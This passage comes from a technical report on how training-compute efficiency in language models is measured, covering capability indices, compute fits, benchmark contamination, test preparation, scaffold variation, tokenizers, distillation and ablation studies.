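Individual scores still change slightly. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) listed GPT-6 Astra first at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Five weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, tied with Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data jointly, so new results can change a model's score even when none of them are for that model.

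The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers were also using more compute, so neither figure is a rate of efficiency progress.

### From capability to compute

To remove the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues use the straight line introduced earlier:

C = k × log F + b

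where F is training compute, the logarithm is natural, and b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. They first estimate k within model families, so that better methods can't pass for the effect of compute. They had enough data for three families from Meta, namely LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. At that rate, going from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's with an unchanged recipe would take about 500 times as much compute.

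With k known, every model that has a compute estimate gets its own b, equal to C − k × log F. Ho and colleagues then follow b over time among the models that set a new record for capability, leaving out distilled models. It rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The scale's arbitrary unit does not affect the ratio, because doubling every capability would double both b and k.

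In the same period, the best capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Since b rises by about 0.3, roughly half of that improvement would have happened even if developers had kept training compute constant.

A developer can set a capability record by spending more, so record-setting models don't always have the best methods. When Ho and colleagues instead follow the models with the highest b at each date, the central estimate rises from 6× to 9× per year.

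### How much depends on k

The answer changes considerably with the models used to estimate k:

| Models used for k | k | Rate among record-capability models (95% interval) | Rate among models with record b (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |
| Qwen 2.5 (distilled models included) | 0.15 | 8× (4–20×) | 10× (9–20×) |
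| All models with a compute estimate | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) | 3.5× (2.6–4.8×) |

A small k raises the rate because k is the denominator of the ratio and because compute then accounts for less of the growth in capability, and b for more. The yearly rise in b is 0.26 with LLaMA 2's slope and 0.40 with LLaMA 3.1's.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Distillation would have made the smaller models unusually good for their size and flattened the line, but as far as they know, Meta didn't distil them.

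The September 2026 index data suggest another possible explanation. Llama 3.1's versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115, 125 and 129. If all three were trained on the same amount of text, the score rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute between the first two models, but by only about 5 between the last two. The relationship might not be a straight line even within one family, in which case k depends on which model sizes are in the sample.

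It might also be noise. The 90% interval for the 8-billion-parameter model runs from 104 to 121, which is wider than the gap between the smallest and largest models in the family. In the Llama 2 family, the 34-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 13-billion-parameter one. A slope fitted to four such points can easily be wrong by a third, which is enough to change the 6× figure substantially.

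Fitting k to all models at once provides far more data, but it attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, because compute grew as methods improved. Ho and colleagues expect this to make k too high and the rate too low. The narrow interval of 2.6–4.8× in the last row reflects how closely the line fits and does not account for this bias.

The obvious remedy is to add the release date to the regression. This one extra variable raises the estimate from about 3× to the 20× per year in Ho's survey. A rate of 20× implies a k of about 0.12.

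More data on small models would help, since k depends on them as much as on the largest models. But Epoch AI says in comments on its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritizes testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier.

### Whether one number is enough

The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. One way to test this is to predict each score from the fitted values and measure the error. The predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Capability also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

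Some of the remaining errors are systematic. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than its overall capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, the Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

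Greg Burnham, who heads Epoch AI's benchmark work, looked for such patterns in essentially the same data using principal components analysis, which finds the few underlying scales that account for most of the variation. Two scales accounted for most of it, and the first is roughly the general capability that Ho and colleagues measure. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

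Newer models show similar differences. Epoch AI now calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general index. GPT-6 Astra got 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering in September 2026. Fable 5.1, which was two points behind it overall, got 167 for software engineering. With the average k from the paper, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores corresponds to about 4.5 times as much training compute. An efficiency curve for mathematics could therefore look quite different from one for software, even if both used the same models.

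The index also leaves out skills that its benchmarks don't test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

The mix of benchmarks affects the general score too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, although the questions would be the same. To check how much the selection matters, Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The yearly growth in the best capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the trials, so the overall trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But this check is less likely to reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, and Ho and colleagues think theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

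### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

Models released at the same time don't all have the same b, and the differences could come from knowledge that only some developers have. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much of the efficiency gain the whole field shares in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

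They use one benchmark, so they don't need a merged scale, but the S-shape remains. They convert each score y, corrected for guessing, into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), and fit

log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The models are grouped into three release periods of nine to twelve months each. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress shared by all developers. The developer term is the same for all of a company's models, regardless of period. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Dividing any of these terms by β converts it into an equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute.

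The fitted β is 0.789. The period term for the last span, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 higher than for the first, October 2022 to September 2023. Shared progress therefore multiplied effective compute by

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

The midpoints of the two spans are about 19 months apart, so the 7.5× gain is roughly 3.5× per year, within the range of Ho and colleagues' estimates. The estimate is quite uncertain, since moving β by one standard error in either direction changes the 7.5× to about 5× or 14×. The timing is also odd, because the term for the middle span is already 0.702, which would mean that the field made all its shared progress by mid-2024. When Mertens and colleagues keep only the 122 models from major developers, their coefficients imply a shared gain of 2.2×, but the error is too large to rule out no gain.

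Differences between developers are larger. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. Mertens and colleagues call this advantage a company's secret sauce, which can include private data, better engineering or a strong model to learn from. It could also include preparation for exams of this kind. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimates are too imprecise to show any advantage over small developers, so the ranking of companies is not very reliable. But the broad spread remains when Mertens and colleagues measure time by quarter or as a smooth trend.

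Models from the same company differ surprisingly widely in how efficiently they use compute. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period. With the same compute, two such models might score 60% and 30%. On the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5, the ratio is 186.

However, the remainder also includes errors in the compute figures, changes in a company's methods over time and specialization in other subjects, so not all of it is real efficiency. In addition, 770 entries on the leaderboard derive from 211 base models, and an adapted version usually gets the compute figure of its base. Differences between versions of the same base model come from later training rather than from the main run.

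Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and the remainder specific to individual models accounts for 47%. Differences between developers account for most of the other fifth, and shared progress accounts for the rest.

### Why no single curve describes the industry

Compute contributed the most to the rise in the highest scores. The best model of the first span, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the difference between the companies +0.3, while GPT-4.5's residual contributed −1.3.

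GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, and an overestimate would produce this pattern of a large compute effect and a negative remainder. If the true figure were ten times lower, the effect of compute would fall to about +2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute still had the largest effect. However, the published parts of that breakdown add up to 1.2, not the stated total of 2.5.

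The least compute needed to reach a modest fixed score, however, fell much further. For 15% on MMLU-Pro, it fell 50-fold among the main developers, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and differences between companies contributed about equally to this fall. With small developers included, the fall is about 8,000-fold. Even spread over the full 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, these falls amount to about 6× and 60× per year for the same score on the same test.

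Part of such a fall may come from how compute is counted. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it. The compute figure for Minitron 4B corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens of training text, too few to include the larger model's training.

A fixed-performance curve follows whichever model needed the least compute, so its drops reflect both progress shared across the field and the arrival of an unusually efficient company or an unusually successful model. A 41-fold difference between two models from one company equals about three years of shared progress at 3.5× per year. If the curve passes from an average model to an exceptional one, it can fall that far in a month without any shared progress.

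The number of models matters too. Suppose developers train models to reach the same score without improving their methods, and the models' efficiency varies at random as widely as the 41-fold spread implies. If the spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of 100 models will typically need about a quarter as much compute as the best of 10. Efficiency would therefore appear to improve rapidly in a year when many more developers published models.

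An average such as the 7.5× avoids this problem, but it describes a typical developer, who may be years behind the best. Predicting when at least one developer will be able to reach a capability with little compute requires the curve of the most efficient models, including those from small developers. A company deciding how much compute to buy can learn more from its own past models, because neither the average nor the curve shows what its particular methods can do.

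## Why equal scores can mislead across model families

A fixed-performance curve treats all models that reach the target score as equally capable. This is usually safe within one model family, because the models share a training recipe. Across families, a score may also reflect how much the developer prepared for the test, or who ran it. Even small distortions matter, because scores rise slowly with compute. On MMLU-Pro, the slope that Mertens and colleagues fitted implies that for a model whose undistorted score would be 50%, five extra points have the same effect as 1.8 times as much training compute, and ten extra points the same effect as 3.3 times as much.

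### Training for the test

A language model trained only on ordinary web pages may have learned the answer to an exam question and still get it wrong, because its training data included few questions with four lettered options. Its developer can easily fix this by adding practice questions to the data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this practice in *Training on the Test Task*. They don't consider it cheating, because the data need not include any real test questions. But if newer models were trained on more practice questions than older ones, compute requirements will appear to fall faster than they do.

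They had good reason to suspect this, because from late 2023 developers began to describe such methods in their technical reports. The Qwen and Olmo 1.7 developers included instructions with model answers in the main training run. The StableLM 2 developers rewrote some of their training text to resemble question answering, and the Gemma and Llama 3 developers chose their mix of training text partly by testing which mixes gave the best benchmark scores.

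Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models, which have been through only the main training run, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. The models have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. All of them took MMLU and GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, under identical conditions. The analysis then fits

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

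Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next, they gave every model the same extra training, whether or not its developer had already used similar data. Each model went through about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, three times. This adds very little compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the multiple-choice training takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while every newer model in the sample used at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in its main training run.

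After the preparation, the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones hardly at all. Two further experiments gave the same pattern:

| Comparison | Test | Lead before equal preparation | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
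| Older models with some practice over the same models without it | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with some practice over the same models without it | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer models over older ones, lettered options | ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer models over older ones, lettered options | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The two middle rows show that practice alone can create a gap of about the observed size. The last two rows help rule out leaked questions as the main cause. ARC (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag normally have no lettered options, and testers check which answer has the highest probability under the model. In that form, the newer models led by only 0.1 and 1.2 points. The large gap appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead on it fell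 to 0.8 points.

Equal preparation removed more than four fifths of the apparent progress in the compute–performance frontier. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this progress as the area between the frontier of the older models and the frontier of all 56. The area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Before the preparation, the Qwen 1.5 family beat Llama 2 and Pythia, an older research family, at every level of compute. Afterwards, all three followed nearly the same line.

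Practice also lowers the compute at which a curve can begin. The older models started to score above chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but after 64,000 practice examples they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A fixed-performance curve for a score just above chance would show this as a 23-fold efficiency gain, although the main training run was the same.

Developers may still have made real progress. Many of the newer models are small and read far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, which uses training compute inefficiently but makes the finished model cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matches Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of training compute. To match older models despite this inefficiency, the newer ones probably needed better methods or data. Correcting scores for practice is useful to people who treat the exam as a sign of broader ability, but a forecaster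 predicting exam scores should leave them as they are, because practice is a legitimate way to raise them.

The same problem probably affects other estimates. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects in 36 instruction and chat models and on five more benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. Some of the 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro may therefore come from practice.

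Training for the test can also be hard to spot. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select web pages for their similarity to benchmark questions. The method compares 10 million documents with more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then trains a classifier on the resulting scores to predict scores for the rest of the collection. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark questions, so a search for copied questions would probably not flag them. A gain that seems to come from better data quality may therefore come partly from a closer match to the test.

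Equal preparation is an imperfect correction because the result depends on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared one small mathematics model with 1,000 examples from each of several collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the collection. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Models did almost equally well on questions held back from this practice, so they hadn't simply adapted to particular questions.

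Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, these versions outscored the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models received the same preparatory training, the gap almost vanished, though one version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead. This preparatory training is itself reinforcement learning, so the base model may have learned some reasoning along with the format.

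### Leaked test questions

Contamination is a separate problem. Test questions get into the training data, often with their answers, and the model can then answer them from memory. The developer may not know this has happened, since web text includes copies of many popular benchmarks, and outsiders can rarely check. *Position*, a paper that urges developers to report the overlap between training and test data, found such reports for only 9 of 30 models.

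One way to measure the effect is to write a new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without using language models. To check that the new problems were no harder, the researchers asked annotators to pick out the one new problem in a set of five. The annotators succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which couldn't have seen GSM8K in training, did about equally well on both sets.

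The most affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests partial memorization, though the relationship was loose. Zhang and colleagues also tested little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and many of them did substantially worse on the new problems.

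Contamination therefore seems to affect mostly small models and models from minor developers, the kinds that set a fixed-performance curve after its first point. This makes catching up look faster than it is. At MMLU-Pro's slope, eight extra points near 50% are worth about 2.6 times as much compute. If the first model on a two-year curve is uncontaminated and the last one has those extra points, the yearly rate is overstated by a factor of 1.6.

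Newer evidence suggests that the problem has got worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question, and counted how many other test questions it then reproduced word for word, with the right answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval (a set of programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong:

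| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. The published percentages imply that ERNIE got about 86% right on the fifth of GSM8K that it did not reproduce, compared with 91% overall. On OpenBookQA the figures are 97% and 99%. If those remaining questions were new to the model, the leak added only a few points on these two tests. But ERNIE may have memorized them too without writing them out, so how much the leak inflated its scores is unknown.

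Successive models from one developer can also differ in this respect. On 14% of tasks in the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with 2% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also gives results for 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 76% to 63%. Some of each drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

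Contamination can distort loss too. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trained small models on web text that contained different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. A single copy was enough to bring loss below what the scaling law for clean text predicts with unlimited compute. Comparing the compute needed to reach that loss with and without the test set would therefore show an infinite efficiency gain. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect.

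The best remedy is a private test written after the models' training data was collected. It works only until the questions leak, and showing that a new test is as hard as the old one takes a lot of work.

### One benchmark, many set-ups

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from quite different tests. The tester chooses the instructions, the number of solved examples to show the model first, and the maximum answer length. For tasks that require action, such as fixing software bugs, the tester also needs a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and carries out its commands.

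Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* collects measurements of how much these choices matter. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one unchanged configuration 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tool-using tasks.

| What differed | Benchmark | Scores or difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling settings | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 74–80% for gpt-oss | Epoch AI |
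| Scaffold | SWE-Bench Verified | up to 11% for GPT-5, up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI |
| Software interface to the model | tau-bench (customer service) | 23 points, as reported by the developer MiniMax | Epoch AI |
| Tester | GPQA Diamond | 65% from Anthropic, 55% from Epoch AI, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Epoch AI |
| Nothing | LiveMCPBench | 57.9–76.8% | *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* |

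The prompt differences could be due to chance on such a short test. The spread on LiveMCPBench is wide because the model acts differently in each run and a second language model grades the results against new criteria that it writes each time.

Random variation alone makes efficiency progress look faster, because one lucky run can put a model on the frontier. The LiveMCPBench scores have a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If they are normally distributed, a model whose true average is 5 points below the target will still reach it in about one run out of six. With many low-compute models close to the target, some will probably reach it by chance.

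Changes in scaffolds over time tend to have the same effect. Developers test a new model with current tools, while an old model often keeps the score it got with older ones. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, which means many old models might score considerably higher if someone tested them again with current tools. In the other direction, companies that host open models make more errors with newly released ones, which can lower a new model's first scores.

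Scores that developers publish are particularly hard to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-Bench Verified, lists some of the differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI ran that benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged the results of 25 attempts. OpenAI used the same 477 tasks throughout.

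Merged scales have the same problem. Ho and colleagues used consistent set-ups for the tests that Epoch AI ran itself, but the results they took from elsewhere generally used different scaffolds for different models. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across the available settings. This protects a model from one bad set-up, but favours models that people have tested in many ways.

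Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how far a ranking of models depends on the scaffold. They split the variation in results into parts and define

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(n × s)]

V is variance, n is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. V(model × scaffold) is large when some models do unusually well with particular scaffolds. If it is as large as V(model) and testers used two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks.

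Across 22 benchmarks of agent tasks, rankings of complete systems (each a model with a fixed scaffold) had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.1, but spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised their projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

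To compare training recipes, testers should give every model the same scaffold, or the same set of scaffolds and average the results. To find out what the best available system can do, they should give each model the scaffold that suits it best, but then better scaffolds will look like a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score.

### Loss per token

Measuring loss doesn't require multiple-choice questions or scaffolds, but loss per token depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, and longer tokens are usually harder to predict. A model that uses such a tokenizer can therefore have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the whole text better.

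The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that the tokenizer can't change, such as the number of bytes in the text (in English, roughly one per letter):

bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss from natural logarithms into bits. In this invented example, two models predict the same text of one million bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
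|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss per token | 2.80 | 3.30 |
| Total loss | 700,000 | 660,000 |
| Bits per byte | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Model B has a higher loss per token but is the better predictor. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues found, comparing losses per token would imply that reaching A's performance takes about 27 times as much compute as reaching B's. The correct comparison implies that reaching B's performance takes about 3.2 times as much compute as reaching A's.

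If vocabularies grow over time, losses per token understate progress, whereas most errors in this section overstate it. The effect may be small, since allowing for vocabulary size shortened the halving time by only about a tenth in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

Losses in bits per byte still aren't comparable across different texts. Computer code is more repetitive than a novel, so a model tested on code may have a lower loss than an equally good model tested on a novel. Even on the same text, a model has an advantage if its training data were similar, as when a model trained on a lot of Wikipedia is tested on text from Wikipedia.

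### Compute that another model used

A model's compute figure can leave out much of the compute that went into producing the model, even when its score and test conditions are sound. This happens with distillation and with synthetic data, which is training text that another model wrote. The usual figure covers the student's training run but omits the teacher's.

DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Taken at face value, this is about a 33× gain in training efficiency. That figure is too high for a fixed-performance comparison, even before counting the compute used to train BERT, because BERT would presumably have needed less than its full training compute to reach DistilBERT's performance.

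If BERT's training took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT's took 3. Adding the compute for BERT, its teacher, brings the total to 103, so the first student saves nothing. If the teacher's compute is divided equally among ten students, each has a total of 13. The compute to count for each student depends on how many students there are and whether someone would have trained the teacher anyway.

The teacher also needs compute to produce the lessons. By the operation counts behind the 6 × N × D formula, a teacher uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, and a student uses about six per parameter to train on it once. The ratio of writing to training is therefore

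(2 × teacher's parameters) / (6 × student's parameters)

If the teacher is 30 times the size of the student, generating the text takes ten times as much compute as training the student on it. Reusing the text lowers this ratio, and discarding bad answers raises it.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a more recent case, kept its lead when Wang and Heckel gave all the Qwen2.5-Math versions the same preparation, which they take as a sign that a strong teacher can pass on real reasoning ability. A compute figure for the student's own training would leave out the teacher's compute. The Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as an example of gains from synthetic data, are similar. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on Zhang and colleagues' new arithmetic problems than on GSM8K, but it still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. So leaked questions can explain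 only part of Phi-2's apparent efficiency, and some of the rest may come from compute that other models used.

Researchers disagree about whether distilled models belong on the curve. Ho and colleagues exclude them from their main analysis because they want to measure how capability relates to the compute of the final training run, and a teacher model's contribution could distort that relationship. They acknowledge that some distilled models may remain, since developers often don't disclose distillation. Their results changed little when they included the known distilled models.

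Scher includes distilled models. He sees no principled reason to leave them out of a study of catching up, since developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. He notes that this practice depends on access, because the owner of a strong model can restrict who uses it.

Whether to include distilled models depends on the question. Scher's curve, which includes them, shows how little compute a developer needs today, given the models that already exist. A curve without them is better for estimating what a training recipe can achieve without a stronger teacher model. It would help if developers separately reported the student's compute, the compute used to generate its data, and the teacher's training compute.

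### When a comparison is informative

A comparison between model families is good evidence about training efficiency when:

- Every model took the same version of the test, with the same prompts, tools and limits on how long it could think, and the difference in scores is larger than the variation between repeated runs.
- Every model had the same preparation for the type of task.
- The questions are newer than all the training data, or the scores hold up on freshly written questions of equal difficulty.
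- Any losses are in bits per byte, on the same unseen text.
- The compute figures cover the same stages of training and treat teachers in the same way, and they differ by more than their margins of error.
- The result holds on several benchmarks, so that it doesn't depend on one family's special strengths.

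## Experiments on what moves the frontier

Comparing released models shows how far compute requirements have fallen, but not which changes were responsible. Researchers can test individual changes by training models that differ in one respect and measuring the compute each needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the main advances in language modelling between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues' scaling-law fit implies that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold over that period, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredth of that gain in small models. They argue that most of the rest comes from two changes whose benefit grows with compute.

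### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced individual components with their predecessors, an approach called ablation. They adjusted the learning rate for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| What changed | From | To | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
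| Point at which each layer rescales its numbers | after the main operation | before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW, which adapts the step for each parameter | 1.67× |
| Encoding of word order | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Rescaling formula | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | older schedules | cosine decay | under 1.05× |

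Each of these gains is below 2×, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that undoing every change except the optimizer would require 3.55 times as much compute, but the measured figure is 1.33×. For reverting all the way to an LSTM (long short-term memory, the standard recurrent network before the Transformer), multiplication predicts 21.7×, but the measured gain is 7.9×.

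This is likely because developers choose components to suit each other, so an old part may do more harm in a modern network than it did in the network it came from. For example, Adam, a close relative of AdamW, helps Transformers, but most developers of leading LSTMs preferred other optimizers.

Some of the shortfall may come from how the gains were measured. The 1.33× and 7.9× are based on curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the gains in the table come from individual training runs. Using individual runs throughout gives 2.7×, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×, and 5.9×, which is even further from 21.7×.

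Gundlach and colleagues then add estimates from the literature for advances they couldn't easily test: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for tokenizers. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76×, still a factor of 290 below 22,000×.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

To see whether scale could fill the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Transformers in the style of 2017 and modern Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. All of them read the same web text and used the same tokenizer. For each design, the best losses fit a power law above a floor of 1.9:

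| Design | Fitted loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| 2017-style Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss above the floor by 14% for an LSTM and by 19% for a modern Transformer. The effect of this difference on the compute-equivalent gain takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the old method, trained with compute C, and the new one, trained with C′, follow

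old: L − E = A × C^(−α)

new: L − E = B × C′^(−β)

where E is the floor. Setting the two losses equal and solving for C′ gives

C′ = (B/A)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

and the gain is therefore

C / C′ = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain rises with C for as long as both power laws hold. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the fitted values give a gain of about 0.00024 × C^0.28:

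| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Loss reached | Modern Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7× |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26× |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94× |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340× |

The published exponents are rounded, so these figures are approximate. Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a lower loss. Even the 29× seems to need some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need around 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss, and the largest LSTM in the experiment used roughly a tenth of that.

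The 2017-style and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements in the first table shift the curve but hardly change its slope. Changing the optimizer doesn't affect the slope much either.

The other scale-dependent change is in how compute is divided between model size and training data, rather than in architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws suggested putting most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla law of 2022 suggested increasing model size and training text at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to calculate the gain from this change, instead of training models to measure it. They got 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP.

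### Extending the lines to 2023

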